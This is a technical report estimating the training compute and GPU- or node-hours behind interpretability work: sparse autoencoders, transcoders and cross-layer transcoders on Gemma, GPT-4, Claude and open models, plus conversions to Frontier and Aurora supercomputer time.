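The token assumption has some support. The *Gemma Scope 2* technical paper reports that the team largely kept its earlier training method, and the amount of stored data is also consistent with the assumption. Transcoders need the MLP block's input as well as its output, so each token requires four stored vectors per layer. At 32 bits per number, as in the first suite, one token's vectors from all five models take up 10.3 megabytes, and 8 billion tokens take up 83 petabytes. That leaves 27 of the 110 petabytes for chat data and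 the longest runs (all derived). If the team stored 16-bit numbers instead, twice as many tokens would fit, and the compute could be up to about twice as high.

| | Gemma Scope | Gemma Scope 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Subject models | Gemma 2: 2B, 9B, a few layers of 27B | Gemma 3: 270M, 1B, 4B, 12B, 27B |
| Autoencoders and transcoders, counting variants | over 2,000 (published) | about 4,700 for the base models (derived) |
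| Training tokens for each | 4 to 16 billion (published) | 4 to 16 billion (assumption) |
| Stored activations | about 20 PiB, or 22.5 PB (published) | about 110 PB (published) |
| Training compute | over 6.3 × 10²² FLOP (derived from a published share) | about 2.3 × 10²³ FLOP (derived, with assumed tokens) |

The *Gemma 3 Technical Report* (2025) gives 27 billion language parameters and 14 trillion training tokens for the largest Gemma 3 model, which implies about 2.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP of training compute (derived). The interpretability suite for the whole family would then have used about a tenth as much compute as training that model.

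This estimate leaves out the versions for chat models. Every autoencoder in the release has a counterpart for the chat-tuned version of its subject model, which brings the number of single-layer networks to about 9,400 (derived). The team made these counterparts by training the finished base-model autoencoders further on conversations, which converged faster than training from scratch. The paper does not give the length of this extra training.

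It also leaves out end-to-end finetuning, a more compute-intensive step that the team applied to a few autoencoders. In this step, the autoencoder's reconstruction replaces the original vector inside the subject model, and training also reduces the resulting change in the model's predictions. The gradients therefore have to pass back through the subject model. *Transcoder Adapters for Reasoning-Model Diffing* (2026), which trains similar networks on every layer of a model, counts 2N FLOP per token for the forward pass and another 2N for gradients through weights that stay fixed. For the largest Gemma 3 model, this is up to 108 billion FLOP per token, more than six times the compute needed to train a 262,144-latent autoencoder on stored vectors (derived). A short finetune of a few autoencoders is feasible, but training thousands of them this way would take far more compute than the suite did.

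### Why the cost of multi-layer models grows with the square of the layers

A concept may be spread over several layers of a language model, and an autoencoder trained on one layer captures only part of it. Gemma Scope 2 therefore includes two kinds of multi-layer model. Its crosscoders rebuild the residual stream at four layers together. Each latent reads from one of the four and helps rebuild that layer and the later ones. Its cross-layer transcoders do the same for the MLP blocks of all layers, so a latent in layer 3 of a 26-layer model helps predict 24 outputs.

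Each of those outputs needs its own decoder weights. With a fixed number of latents in each layer, every layer of a cross-layer transcoder has one encoder matrix, plus one decoder matrix for itself and one for each later layer. A model with L layers therefore needs L encoder matrices and L(L + 1)/2 decoder matrices. For the 26 layers of Gemma 3 1B, that makes 26 encoder matrices and 351 decoder matrices, while a set of ordinary transcoders would have 26 of each. The cross-layer version has seven times as many parameters and, with dense multiplication, needs seven times the compute. Going from 26 to 52 layers would multiply its compute by 3.8 (all derived).

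For a model as large as Gemma 3 27B, a cross-layer transcoder with only 16,384 latents in each of the 62 layers would have about 177 billion parameters, slightly more than GPT-3 (derived). Ordinary transcoders of that width would have 11 billion in total. Google's *gemma-scope-2-4b-it*, a description of the files for one of the models, lists crosscoders for every base model but cross-layer transcoders only for the 270M and 1B sizes.

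Anthropic, which introduced cross-layer transcoders, has estimated the compute needed to train them on Google's earlier Gemma 2 models. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) estimates 3.8 × 10²⁰ FLOP for a transcoder with 2 million latents trained on Gemma 2 2B for 1 billion tokens, and 6.9 × 10²¹ FLOP for one with 5 million latents trained on Gemma 2 9B for 3 billion tokens. Assuming six FLOP per parameter per token gives both figures to within about 5% (derived). The larger transcoder would take about 11% as much compute as all of Gemma Scope, although it would train on fewer tokens than any autoencoder in that suite (derived).

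Cross-layer transcoders may still be worth the compute. Ameisen and colleagues compared them with ordinary transcoders at equal training compute and found that the cross-layer ones were better on some measures and about equal on others, because they needed far fewer latents for the same performance.

### How Google DeepMind kept the multi-layer models affordable

The sparse kernels described earlier save more compute here than in an ordinary autoencoder, because nearly all of the weights are in the decoder. Most of the remaining compute is in the encoder, which has only one matrix per layer. Ameisen and colleagues estimate that the kernels could reduce compute by a factor of up to half the number of layers, which is 13 for Gemma 3 1B (derived).

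Ameisen and colleagues did not use such kernels themselves. Their transcoders use learned thresholds, as Gemma Scope does, and the usual way of training thresholds sends gradients to some inactive latents too. A kernel that skips all inactive latents would lose those gradients. The team thought this might not matter but had not tried it. Google DeepMind trained its multi-layer models with learned thresholds and a variant of the kernels, so the two can be combined in some form.

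Sparse kernels do not shrink the weights, which still have to fit in memory. *Gemma Scope 2* describes splitting the decoder over many chips and giving them all the same tokens. More commonly, each chip gets a full copy of the weights and different tokens, but then the chips have to add up their gradients after every step, and the gradients are as large as the weights. When the weights are split, each chip keeps its own gradients and sends only its part of the predicted vectors. Even that traffic is heavy when there are many layers. Ameisen and colleagues estimate that a cross-layer transcoder performs the same number of FLOP per chip as ordinary transcoders, but multiplies the network bandwidth needed by the number of layers in the model.

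Google DeepMind also initialized the multi-layer models with latents from the finished single-layer autoencoders instead of random weights. Simply combining these latents gave poor results, because autoencoders on different layers had often learned nearly the same concept. The team therefore went through the layers in order and, each time it picked a latent, excluded the most similar latents in later layers. The combined model began with too many active latents per token, and training reduced the number to the target over 50,000 steps.

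For one crosscoder, the team tracked how far the decoder directions moved from their starting values. The final directions were still fairly similar to the initial ones, so the single-layer latents had been a useful start. The paper reports that this method shortened training but does not measure the saving, part of which depends on having already trained the single-layer suite.

Training all the crosscoders and cross-layer transcoders for the base models would take about 1.2 × 10²² FLOP (derived), assuming dense multiplication, 8 billion tokens each, and listed widths that are totals over all layers. Sparse kernels would reduce this figure. It is about 5% of the estimate for the single-layer suites, so under these assumptions the multi-layer models account for little of Gemma Scope 2's compute, although they were hard to engineer.

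### How real running times compare with FLOP estimates

Ameisen and colleagues converted their estimates into 210 and 3,844 hours on one Nvidia H100, a common data-centre GPU, at 50% utilisation. At that rate, Gemma Scope would take about 35,000 H100-hours (derived). Smaller teams have since published measured times, which suggest 50% is optimistic for cross-layer transcoders.

*CLT-Forge* (2026) presents an open software library for training cross-layer transcoders. One training run on Llama 3.2 1B used 65,536 latents per layer and 307 million tokens, and took 17 hours and 35 minutes on eight H100s. The dense formula gives 3.8 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, so each GPU achieved about 74 TFLOP/s, roughly 7% of its peak. At that rate, Anthropic's 210-hour figure for Gemma 2 2B would rise to about 1,400 hours (all derived). The measured time may include work other than training, such as running the subject model,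 and a company's own code may be much faster.

*Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) gives an idea of an academic budget for single-layer work. Training five transcoders on all layers of Gemma 3 4B took about 140 hours on one H200, a version of the H100 with more memory. All the training for the paper, including sweeps, took between 665 and 790 hours, and evaluation added about 230 (derived). At Anthropic's assumed speed, training Gemma Scope would take around 50 times as long as all the training for the paper. Lieberum and colleagues released Gemma Scope's weights to help research groups outside industry, few of which could afford to train a comparable suite.

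## What did the runs on Claude 3 Sonnet, GPT-4 and later models cost?

OpenAI's autoencoder on GPT-4 took roughly 1 to 2 × 10²² FLOP to train, about a quarter as much as the whole Gemma Scope suite. The compute used for Anthropic's largest autoencoder on Claude 3 Sonnet is much less certain, because Anthropic did not disclose the length of the activation vectors or the number of training tokens. Plausible values for these give a the range of 1.4 × 10²¹ to 2 × 10²³ FLOP. A later Anthropic run, on Claude 3.5 Haiku, probably took more compute than either. All of these estimates are derived. Academic groups usually report GPU time instead of FLOP, and their runs are hundreds of times smaller.

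### OpenAI's autoencoder on GPT-4

The training formula needs three numbers, and Gao and colleagues published two of them: 16 million latents and 40 billion tokens. The missing one is d, the length of GPT-4's activation vectors. Most widths in their paper are powers of two, so "16 million" presumably means 2²⁴, or 16,777,216. With ideal sparse kernels, training takes 2nd FLOP per token, which gives

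2 × 16,777,216 × 40 × 10⁹ × d ≈ 1.3 × 10¹⁸ × d FLOP.

Dense training would take six times as much. The table applies both counts to three assumed values of d, the middle of which is GPT-3's vector length. Every column after the first is derived.

| Assumed d | Weights in the autoencoder | FLOP with sparse kernels | FLOP if dense |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8,192 | 275 billion | 1.1 × 10²² | 6.6 × 10²² |
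| 12,288 | 412 billion | 1.6 × 10²² | 9.9 × 10²² |
| 16,384 | 550 billion | 2.2 × 10²² | 1.3 × 10²³ |

The sparse column is the better estimate because OpenAI used its sparse kernels for this run. Gao and colleagues found that the encoder's forward pass, the only dense operation left, made up much of the compute, which matches the formula. Their auxiliary loss for dead latents adds about 10% to the compute, raising the middle estimate to 1.8 × 10²² FLOP (derived).

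Even without that addition, the middle estimate is about 5% of GPT-3's training compute and 23 times the largest single run in Gemma Scope (both derived). The autoencoder would have more than twice as many weights as GPT-3. Its 412 billion weights would fill 1.6 terabytes at 32 bits each, far more than one GPU can hold, so OpenAI split the latents into 512 shards, or 32,768 latents per shard (derived).

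If each shard had its own GPU, the run needed at least 512 of them. On 512 Nvidia A100s, a common data-centre GPU at the time, the middle estimate comes to about 2.4 days at 50% utilisation, against 14 days for dense training (derived; the GPU model and utilisation are assumptions). The real gap was probably wider, because Gao and colleagues report that a naive program can be ten times slower than theirs at the largest scales, compared with a sixfold saving in FLOP. Their kernels also reduced memory use and memory traffic, which a FLOP count leaves out.

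Gao and colleagues did not have enough compute to train this autoencoder until its error stopped falling, and wider autoencoders need more tokens to reach that point. The estimates above therefore cover only partial training, and full training would have taken more compute.

### Running GPT-4 may have cost as much as training the autoencoder

OpenAI also had to run GPT-4 over the training text, up to the layer whose activations it recorded. This took about 1.7N FLOP per token, where N is the number of parameters GPT-4 uses per token. OpenAI has not published N either.

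With d = 12,288, extraction and sparse training take the same amount of compute if GPT-4 uses about 250 billion parameters per token. The two are equal at 165 billion for the smallest d in the table and 330 billion for the largest. If GPT-4 used 175 billion parameters per token, as GPT-3 does, extraction would have taken 1.2 × 10²² FLOP and the whole run 2.8 × 10²² (all derived).

This calculation assumes that OpenAI extracted every training vector once. In some of their GPT-2 experiments, Gao and colleagues went through the same text several times. If they also did so with GPT-4 and kept the vectors, extraction took less compute than calculated here.

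Training the autoencoder and extracting activations from GPT-4 took similar amounts of compute because sparse kernels removed five sixths of the training compute. Dense training would have taken several times as much compute as extraction for most plausible sizes of GPT-4. With the sparse kernels, running GPT-4 made up a large share of the total, which limited how much better autoencoder software could have reduced it.

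### What OpenAI's scaling figure can confirm

Gao and colleagues plotted the reconstruction error of their GPT-4 autoencoders against training compute, expressed as a fraction of the FLOP used in GPT-4's pretraining, the main phase of its training. OpenAI has not published that total, so the plot alone cannot confirm the estimate.

If GPT-4's pretraining took 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP (an assumption), the middle estimate for the autoencoder, which assumes a sparse run, is 8 × 10⁻⁴ of that, or 0.08%. The dense estimate is 5 × 10⁻³ (both derived). The labels on Gao and colleagues' axis are at 10⁻⁹, 10⁻⁷ and 10⁻⁵, so the sparse estimate is about 80 times the last label. Since the labels are a factor of 100 apart, the axis could extend almost to 10⁻³ without another one. A sparse run with d = 12,288 would then just fit at the right-hand edge, but a dense run would not.

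Gao and colleagues do not say whether the plotted points include the 16-million-latent run. The highest label on the colour scale for the number of latents is 10 million, which isn't enough to tell.

The curve they fitted to the points is

error = 0.09 + 0.056 × C^(−0.084),

where C is compute as a fraction of GPT-4's pretraining and the error is relative to always predicting the average activation vector. It predicts an error of 0.24 at 10⁻⁵, 0.19 for the sparse estimate and 0.18 for the dense one (all derived). The curve is so flat by then that even the run's exact error would say little about its compute. The figure is compatible with the estimate of 1 to 2 × 10²² FLOP but can't confirm it.

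When Gao and colleagues replaced GPT-4's activation vectors with the autoencoder's reconstructions, GPT-4's predictions became about as good as those of a model trained with 10% of GPT-4's compute. The autoencoder therefore lost a good deal of what GPT-4 had learned. Under the assumption above, training it took about a thousandth of GPT-4's pretraining compute.

### Anthropic's autoencoders on Claude 3 Sonnet

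Anthropic disclosed less. Templeton and colleagues give the exact widths of their three autoencoders, the largest of which has 33,554,432 latents, and say that the activations came from halfway through the model. They say they withheld Claude 3 Sonnet's size and left the units off some plots because the model is proprietary "for both safety and competitive reasons". They also did not publish the number of training tokens, the total FLOP or d.

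They chose the length of the largest run by training many smaller autoencoders with different numbers of latents and training steps. They used the trends to find the number of steps that would give the lowest loss for a fixed compute budget. Each vector was used only once, so the number of tokens is the number of steps times the batch size.

A month earlier, the same team had described its usual settings in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024), a set of informal research notes. The notes recommend 200,000 steps as a reasonable default, with batches of 2,048 or 4,096 vectors, which comes to about 0.4 or 0.8 billion tokens (derived). But Anthropic also used its scaling laws to adjust the number of steps, and the examples in the notes have only 131,072 latents, while the team had by then trained autoencoders with up to several million.

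The largest Claude 3 Sonnet autoencoder has 256 times as many latents as those examples, so the default is probably far too low. Templeton and colleagues found that the best number of steps rises with the compute budget, but somewhat more slowly than the best number of latents. If tokens had grown in proportion to latents, the run would have used 210 billion tokens (derived).

Anthropic's later work is a better guide. In 2025, Ameisen and colleagues trained a cross-layer transcoder with 30 million latents on about 16 billion tokens. Its design is different, but it came from the same group and has nearly the same number of latents as this run. The next table therefore uses 16 billion tokens as its middle value, between Anthropic's default and OpenAI's 40 billion. The vector lengths range from slightly less than Gemma 2 27B's to GPT-3's. All the token counts and vector lengths are assumptions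 for this run, and the results, in units of 10²² FLOP, are derived.

| Assumed training tokens | d = 4,096 | d = 8,192 | d = 12,288 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 billion | 0.14 | 0.27 | 0.41 |
| 16 billion | 2.6 | 5.3 | 7.9 |
| 40 billion | 6.6 | 13 | 20 |

The highest value is almost 150 times the lowest, and most of that spread comes from the number of tokens. The middle estimate, 5.3 × 10²² FLOP, is almost as much compute as all of Gemma Scope used. Nothing Anthropic has published rules out a value several times higher or lower.

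The table uses 12nd FLOP per token, which assumes dense training. Anthropic probably trained densely, because a year later Ameisen and colleagues still listed sparse kernels among the optimisations they had not tried. However, Templeton and colleagues' equations have no pre-bias, so 10nd is more exact, and every entry may be about 20% too high.

Other costs push the total up:

- The autoencoders with 1 and 4 million latents add at most 16% if they trained on no more tokens than the largest one (derived).
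- Templeton and colleagues tried several learning rates within a narrow range and kept the one with the lowest loss. If they did this at full size, they paid for the largest run several times.
- The many smaller runs behind the scaling laws also took compute, and Anthropic has not published how much.

Extraction almost certainly took much less compute than training the autoencoder. Recording activations halfway through a model that uses N parameters per token takes about N FLOP per token, while dense training of the largest autoencoder takes 3.3 × 10¹² if d is 8,192. The two would be equal only if Claude 3 Sonnet used 3.3 trillion parameters per token. If it used 70 billion (an assumption), extraction would add only 2% to the training compute (derived). For OpenAI, extraction took more compute than training, mostly because of the difference in kernels.

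If the middle estimates are right, Anthropic used about three times as much training compute as OpenAI but ended up with fewer live latents. The published shares of dead latents, 65% for Anthropic and 7% for OpenAI, imply that about 12 million of Anthropic's latents and 15.6 million of OpenAI's were alive at the end of training.

### Cross-layer transcoders on Claude 3.5 Haiku

Anthropic's next large project used cross-layer transcoders instead of single-layer autoencoders. Ameisen and colleagues trained them on a small 18-layer research model and on Claude 3.5 Haiku. The largest transcoder for the research model had 10 million latents and was trained on about 3 billion tokens, while the largest for Haiku had 30 million latents and was trained on about 16 billion tokens.

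The 30 million latents are the total over all layers, so the number looks similar to that of the Claude 3 Sonnet autoencoder. The cost is much higher, because of the extra decoder weights. With F latents in total and L layers, there are F × d encoder weights and about F × d × (L + 1)/2 decoder weights. At six FLOP per weight per token, the Haiku run took about

1.4 × 10¹⁸ × d × (L + 3) FLOP.

Anthropic has published neither d nor L for Haiku, so these estimates are derived from assumed dimensions. With 32 layers and d = 4,096, the run would have used 2.1 × 10²³ FLOP, and the transcoder would have about 2 trillion weights. The compute estimate falls to 1.2 × 10²³ FLOP with 24 layers and d = 3,072, and rises to 4.5 × 10²³ with 48 layers and d = 6,144. Even the lowest estimate is twice the total for Gemma Scope. The middle one is close to the estimate for Gemma Scope 2, which contains thousands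 of separate networks.

The run on the 18-layer model was much smaller. That model has no MLP block in its first layer, so its transcoder covers 17 layers, and training took about 1.8 × 10¹⁸ × d FLOP. If we assume d is between 1,024 and 4,096, the derived total is 1.8 × 10²¹ to 7.4 × 10²¹ FLOP.

Anthropic's only published compute figures for cross-layer transcoders are the two estimates for Gemma 2 described earlier. They are planning figures for other groups, and Anthropic did not report training either transcoder. At the speed assumed for Gemma 2, about 1.8 × 10¹⁸ FLOP per H100-hour, the middle estimate for Haiku is about 115,000 H100-hours. For the autoencoders, the middle estimates are about 29,000 H100-hours for Claude 3 Sonnet and about 9,000 for GPT-4 (all derived).

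Ameisen and colleagues say the up-front cost of training a cross-layer transcoder can be significant. They justify it by reuse, since one transcoder lets them trace the model's computation on any number of prompts. For groups with smaller budgets, they say ordinary transcoders, or even the model's own neurons, can still give useful insights.

### Autoencoders on very large open models

Companies that release a model's weights also publish its dimensions, but the other numbers needed to estimate an autoencoder's training compute can still be missing. The interpretability company Goodfire trained two autoencoders on DeepSeek R1, a 671-billion-parameter reasoning model, and released them in 2025. Goodfire's *Under the Hood of a Reasoning Model* describes them as the first public autoencoders for a model of that size. One was trained on a custom set of reasoning examples and the other on a large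 collection of mathematics problems. The announcement doesn't include their width, token count or GPU-hours.

The highest latent number it shows is 24186, so the autoencoder for general reasoning must have at least about 24,000 latents (derived). R1 uses 37 billion parameters per token and has activation vectors of 7,168 numbers, so an autoencoder would need about 860,000 latents before training it densely took as much compute as a full forward pass of R1 (derived). Unless Goodfire's autoencoders are far wider than the latent numbers suggest, running R1 took most of the compute.

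That fits Goodfire's description of running the model at scale as an engineering challenge, for which it built a custom inference engine. The company later harvested 3 billion activations in one night from Kimi K2 Thinking, a trillion-parameter model, according to its *interpretability infra at frontier scale*.

These projects divide their compute differently from Anthropic's and OpenAI's. Dense training of an autoencoder with 65,536 latents on R1 would take about 5.6 × 10⁹ FLOP per token, against 7.4 × 10¹⁰ for a full pass through R1 (derived, with the width assumed). Doubling the autoencoder's width would raise the total by only 7%.

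### Academic runs with measured GPU time

University groups mostly work with models of a few billion parameters and report how long their GPUs ran. That time covers everything the GPUs did, including waiting for data, so it is a better guide to the bill than a FLOP estimate. It also gives an upper limit on the compute, because no run can exceed the GPU's peak speed. An A100 can perform at most 1.1 × 10¹⁸ BF16 FLOP in an hour, and an H100 at most 3.6 × 10¹⁸ (derived from Nvidia's published peaks).

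In *Teach the Way It Thinks*, Jing, Dai and colleagues (2026) used autoencoders to choose and order the training examples for a mathematics model. They trained one autoencoder on layer 27 of each of two small models, which took 116 A100-hours for Qwen3-1.7B and 352 for Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B. Both autoencoders had 64 times as many latents as the activation vector has dimensions.

Both runs used the same 80 GB of text, or about 20 billion tokens assuming four bytes per token, and the second model is the smaller of the two. With dense training, the second run would have needed about a quarter less compute than the first, including extraction, but it took three times as many GPU-hours. On the same assumptions, the first run would have needed 92% of the GPUs' peak speed, which is not realistic, so it probably used sparse kernels or only part of the text (all derived). Even within one project, GPU-hours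 can depend more on software and hardware details than on FLOP.

The paper also shows how easily a comparison can leave out the compute used to train autoencoders. Jing and colleagues report that selecting training data with their method took 32.6 GPU-hours, compared with 61.7 and 277.4 for two competing methods. They separately list the one-time training of their two autoencoders, which took 468 GPU-hours in total, 14 times as much as the selection step (derived). They had to train the autoencoders themselves because no public ones existed for Qwen models when they began. They note that Qwen-Scope, released in 2026, has since provided some, so later projects can skip this training.

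Small autoencoders take very little GPU time each when many share one extraction of activations. *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?* (2025) compares 90 autoencoders, 30 on each of three models, trained on about 500 million tokens each. Two Nvidia A800s, the version of the A100 made for the Chinese market, took 17 hours for all 30 autoencoders on Gemma 2 2B, 37 hours for Qwen2.5-3B and 60 hours for Gemma 2 9B. That is 1.1 to 4 GPU-hours per autoencoder (derived). The file sizes suggest about 16,000 latents each if the weights are stored at 32 bits, or twice as many at 16 bits (derived).

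Thirty separate full passes through the 9B model would take about 250 GPU-hours at peak speed, twice the 120 GPU-hours that the whole batch took (derived). The researchers therefore almost certainly either shared passes among the autoencoders on that model or stopped each pass well before the last layer.

Longer runs on the same 2B model took about ten times as much GPU time. For *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, Chanin (2026) trained autoencoders on layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B, using about 12 H100-hours each for 1.5 billion tokens and about 3 hours each for 300 million. That is 100 to 125 million tokens per H100-hour. The 30 autoencoders in the previous example processed about 440 million per A800-hour, although the A800 is a much slower chip (both rates are derived). Sharing extraction probably explains part of the difference.

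Chanin tested the standard measures of autoencoder quality, partly by training four slightly different designs three times each, with different random starting points. Only seven of 34 measures reliably told the designs apart. On several of the others, a different design scored best in each of the three repetitions. A researcher who trains each design once may therefore be choosing between them by chance, but training each one three times triples the compute. Chanin's 16 training runs took about 84 H100-hours in total (derived).

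*Train One Sparse Autoencoder Across Multiple Sparsity Budgets* (2025) reports about 20 H100 GPU-days, or 480 H100-hours, for autoencoders trained on a billion tokens each. The total includes preliminary experiments, which can make up much of a project's GPU time. The project used a modified version of OpenAI's sparse kernels, so the kernels are also in use outside the large companies. Even at peak speed, 480 H100-hours is only 1.7 × 10²¹ FLOP, about a tenth of the middle estimate for OpenAI's GPT-4 run (derived).

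### All runs outside the Gemma Scope suites

The table marks each number as published (P), derived (D) or assumed (A). A derived figure that depends on an assumed one is no more reliable than the assumption. The compute column covers training only, except for figures marked "at most". Those are ceilings calculated from GPU-hours at peak speed, so they also include extraction and any other work the GPUs did. A dash means there is no figure.

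| Run | Latents | Vector length d | Training tokens | Compute, FLOP | GPU-hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues, GPT-4 | 16 million (P) | 8,192–16,384 (A) | 40 billion (P) | 1.1–2.2 × 10²² with sparse kernels (D) | – |
| Templeton and colleagues, Claude 3 Sonnet, largest | 33,554,432 (P) | 4,096–12,288 (A) | 0.8–40 billion (A) | 1.4 × 10²¹ to 2.0 × 10²³ (D) | – |
| The same, middle | 4,194,304 (P) | 4,096–12,288 (A) | 0.8–40 billion (A) | 1.7 × 10²⁰ to 2.5 × 10²² (D) | – |
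| The same, smallest | 1,048,576 (P) | 4,096–12,288 (A) | 0.8–40 billion (A) | 4.2 × 10¹⁹ to 6.2 × 10²¹ (D) | – |
| Ameisen and colleagues, Claude 3.5 Haiku, cross-layer | 30 million (P) | 3,072–6,144, with 24–48 layers (A) | 16 billion (P) | 1.2–4.5 × 10²³ (D) | – |
| The same, 18-layer model, cross-layer | 10 million (P) | 1,024–4,096 (A) | 3 billion (P) | 1.8–7.4 × 10²¹ (D) | – |
| The same, estimate for Gemma 2 2B | 2 million (P) | 2,304 (P) | 1 billion (P) | 3.8 × 10²⁰ (P) | 210 H100 (P) |
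| The same, estimate for Gemma 2 9B | 5 million (P) | 3,584 (P) | 3 billion (P) | 6.9 × 10²¹ (P) | 3,844 H100 (P) |
| Goodfire, DeepSeek R1, general reasoning | at least 24,000 (D) | 7,168 (P) | – | – | – |
| Jing and colleagues, Qwen3-1.7B | 131,072 (D) | 2,048 (P) | 20 billion (A) | at most 1.3 × 10²⁰ (D) | 116 A100 (P) |
| The same, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 98,304 (D) | 1,536 (P) | 20 billion (A) | at most 4.0 × 10²⁰ (D) | 352 A100 (P) |
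| *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?*, 90 autoencoders | 16,000–33,000 each (D) | 2,048–3,584 (P) | 0.5 billion each (P) | at most 2.6 × 10²⁰ in total (D) | 228 A800 in total (D) |
| Chanin, Gemma 2 2B, longer runs | – | 2,304 (P) | 1.5 billion (P) | at most 4.3 × 10¹⁹ each (D) | 12 H100 each (P) |
| The same, shorter runs | – | 2,304 (P) | 0.3 billion (P) | at most 1.1 × 10¹⁹ each (D) | 3 H100 each (P) |
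| *Train One Sparse Autoencoder Across Multiple Sparsity Budgets*, whole project | – | – | 1 billion each (P) | at most 1.7 × 10²¹ in total (D) | 480 H100 in total (D) |
| *CLT-Forge*, Llama 3.2 1B, cross-layer | 65,536 per layer (P) | 2,048 (P) | 0.3 billion (P) | 3.8 × 10¹⁹ (D) | 141 H100 (D) |
| *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, Gemma 3 4B, five transcoders | – | 2,560 (P) | – | at most 5.0 × 10²⁰ in total (D) | 140 H200 in total (P) |

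## How many node-hours would these runs take on Frontier and Aurora?

At 30% of peak speed, all of Gemma Scope would take about 38,000 node-hours on Frontier, or about four hours on the whole machine, and about 23,000 node-hours on Aurora. The largest run, Anthropic's cross-layer transcoder on Claude 3.5 Haiku, might take up to 272,000 node-hours on Frontier. Even at 10% of peak speed, it would use less than 1% of Frontier's annual capacity (all derived).

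### The conversion formula

A FLOP total becomes node-hours through one division:

node-hours = FLOP ÷ (peak BF16 FLOP/s per node × utilisation × 3,600).

A Frontier node has a published BF16 peak of 1,532 TFLOP/s. At 30% utilisation, one node-hour therefore supplies 1.65 × 10¹⁸ FLOP (derived).

Aurora's peak throughput is uncertain. The 734 TFLOP/s per card calculated earlier assumes the top clock speed, but *AERIS* (2025), a paper on an Argonne weather model, lists a BF16 peak of 458 TFLOP/s. The same calculation gives that figure at 1.0 GHz (derived). The estimates below use the 420 TFLOP/s per card that Allen and colleagues measured, or 2,520 TFLOP/s per node. Running at 30% of that rate gives 2.72 × 10¹⁸ FLOP per node-hour (derived).

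At equal utilisation, a Frontier node-hour is worth about 1.5 hours on an Nvidia H100, and an Aurora node-hour about 2.5 (derived).

### Measured utilisation on Frontier

Training a language model also consists mostly of 16-bit matrix multiplication, and several groups have timed it on Frontier. In *Optimizing Distributed Training on Frontier for Large Language Models*, Dash, Lyngaas and colleagues (2023) reached 38% of peak with a 22-billion-parameter model, 36% with 175 billion parameters and 32% with a trillion. They ran the largest model for only ten steps because they wanted to measure speed.

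*Democratizing AI* (2025) tested another training library, AxoNN, on up to 4,096 nodes. The model grew with the number of nodes:

| Frontier nodes (derived) | Model parameters | Share of BF16 peak (published) |
|---|---|---|
| 64 | 5 billion | 41.1% |
| 1,024 | 80 billion | 36.3% |
| 2,048 | 160 billion | 32.4% |
| 4,096 | 320 billion | 22.0% |

The drop at the bottom comes from communication between nodes. A suite like Gemma Scope would avoid most of it, since each of its jobs fits on a few nodes at most.

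These tests were short, but a long run has to keep up its speed for days. *Scaling up Test-Time Compute with Latent Reasoning* (2025) describes a language model trained to completion on 512 Frontier nodes. Each GPU sustained 52 to 64 TFLOP/s, or 27 to 33% of peak (derived).

A reasonable middle value for well-tuned software is therefore 30%. Reaching 50% would be very good on Frontier, because the fastest plain matrix multiplication in *Democratizing AI* reached only 65% of the published peak, and a program at 50% would have to average 77% of that speed over the whole run (derived). The low value, 10%, is for software that a team has only just moved to the machine.

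### Measured performance on Aurora

The evidence for Aurora is less direct. In *Scalable Pretraining of Large Mixture of Experts Language Models on Aurora Super Computer*, Vooturi, Kalamkar and colleagues (2026) trained a 220-billion-parameter model on 32 to 1,024 nodes. At 1,024 nodes, each node still did about 90% as much work as in the 32-node job. That is a good result, but it is relative to Aurora's own performance and doesn't show what share of peak performance the nodes reached.

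The HPL-MxP benchmark helps set an upper limit. It solves a large system of equations mostly in 16- and 32-bit arithmetic, then corrects the answer in 64-bit. Allen and colleagues report 11.64 × 10¹⁸ FLOP/s on 9,500 Aurora nodes, which is 49% of the measured matrix-multiplication rate (derived). The 50% case for Aurora is therefore about what a highly tuned benchmark achieves, and the 30% case is an assumption carried over from Frontier.

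The Aurora estimates assume that programs reach 30% of the machine's measured matrix-multiplication rate, which may be too pessimistic. On Frontier, 30% of the published peak is 46% of the measured rate. If programs on Aurora also reached 46% of the measured rate, all the Aurora figures below would fall by about a third (derived).

### Gemma Scope in full

Google DeepMind's published percentages imply about 6.3 × 10²² FLOP for Gemma Scope. On Frontier at 30%, that gives

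6.3 × 10²² ÷ (1.532 × 10¹⁵ × 0.3 × 3,600) ≈ 38,000 node-hours.

This would take 3.9 hours on all 9,856 of Frontier's nodes and 2.2 hours on Aurora's 10,624. The table shows how the result changes with utilisation (all figures derived).

| Utilisation | Frontier node-hours | Hours of the whole machine | Aurora node-hours | Hours of the whole machine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 114,000 | 11.6 | 69,000 | 6.5 |
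| 30% | 38,000 | 3.9 | 23,000 | 2.2 |
| 50% | 23,000 | 2.3 | 14,000 | 1.3 |

The suite consists of more than 2,000 separate jobs of very different lengths, so nobody would run it this way. A typical job, with 131,072 latents on the residual stream of Gemma 2 9B, would take 27 node-hours at 30%. The largest would take 435, or 18 days on a single node (both derived). Training for the language model that used 512 nodes ran in 21 segments of up to 12 hours each. An 18-day job split the same way would need 37, so spreading it over several nodes would be more practical.

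Vooturi and colleagues have already trained two small language models on Aurora, each using 1.3 billion parameters per token and trained on 4 trillion tokens. At six FLOP per parameter per token, the two runs together took 6.2 × 10²² FLOP (derived), almost exactly as much as Gemma Scope.

### Node-hours for every run

The next table converts the FLOP totals from the two previous sections to node-hours. In the compute column, P marks a published figure, D one derived from published numbers, and A one that also depends on an assumption, such as an undisclosed vector length. All node-hours are derived. The full range runs from the lowest compute estimate at 50% utilisation to the highest at 10%.

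| Run | Compute, FLOP | Frontier, 30% | Aurora, 30% | Frontier, full range | Aurora, full range |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma Scope, whole suite | 6.3 × 10²² (D) | 38,000 | 23,000 | 23,000–114,000 | 14,000–69,000 |
| Gemma Scope 2, single-layer suites | 2.3 × 10²³ (A) | 139,000 | 85,000 | 83,000–417,000 | 51,000–254,000 |
| OpenAI, GPT-4 | 1.1–2.2 × 10²² (A) | 6,600–13,300 | 4,000–8,100 | 4,000–40,000 | 2,400–24,000 |
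| Anthropic, Claude 3 Sonnet, largest | 1.4 × 10²¹ to 2.0 × 10²³ (A) | 850–121,000 | 510–73,000 | 510–363,000 | 310–220,000 |
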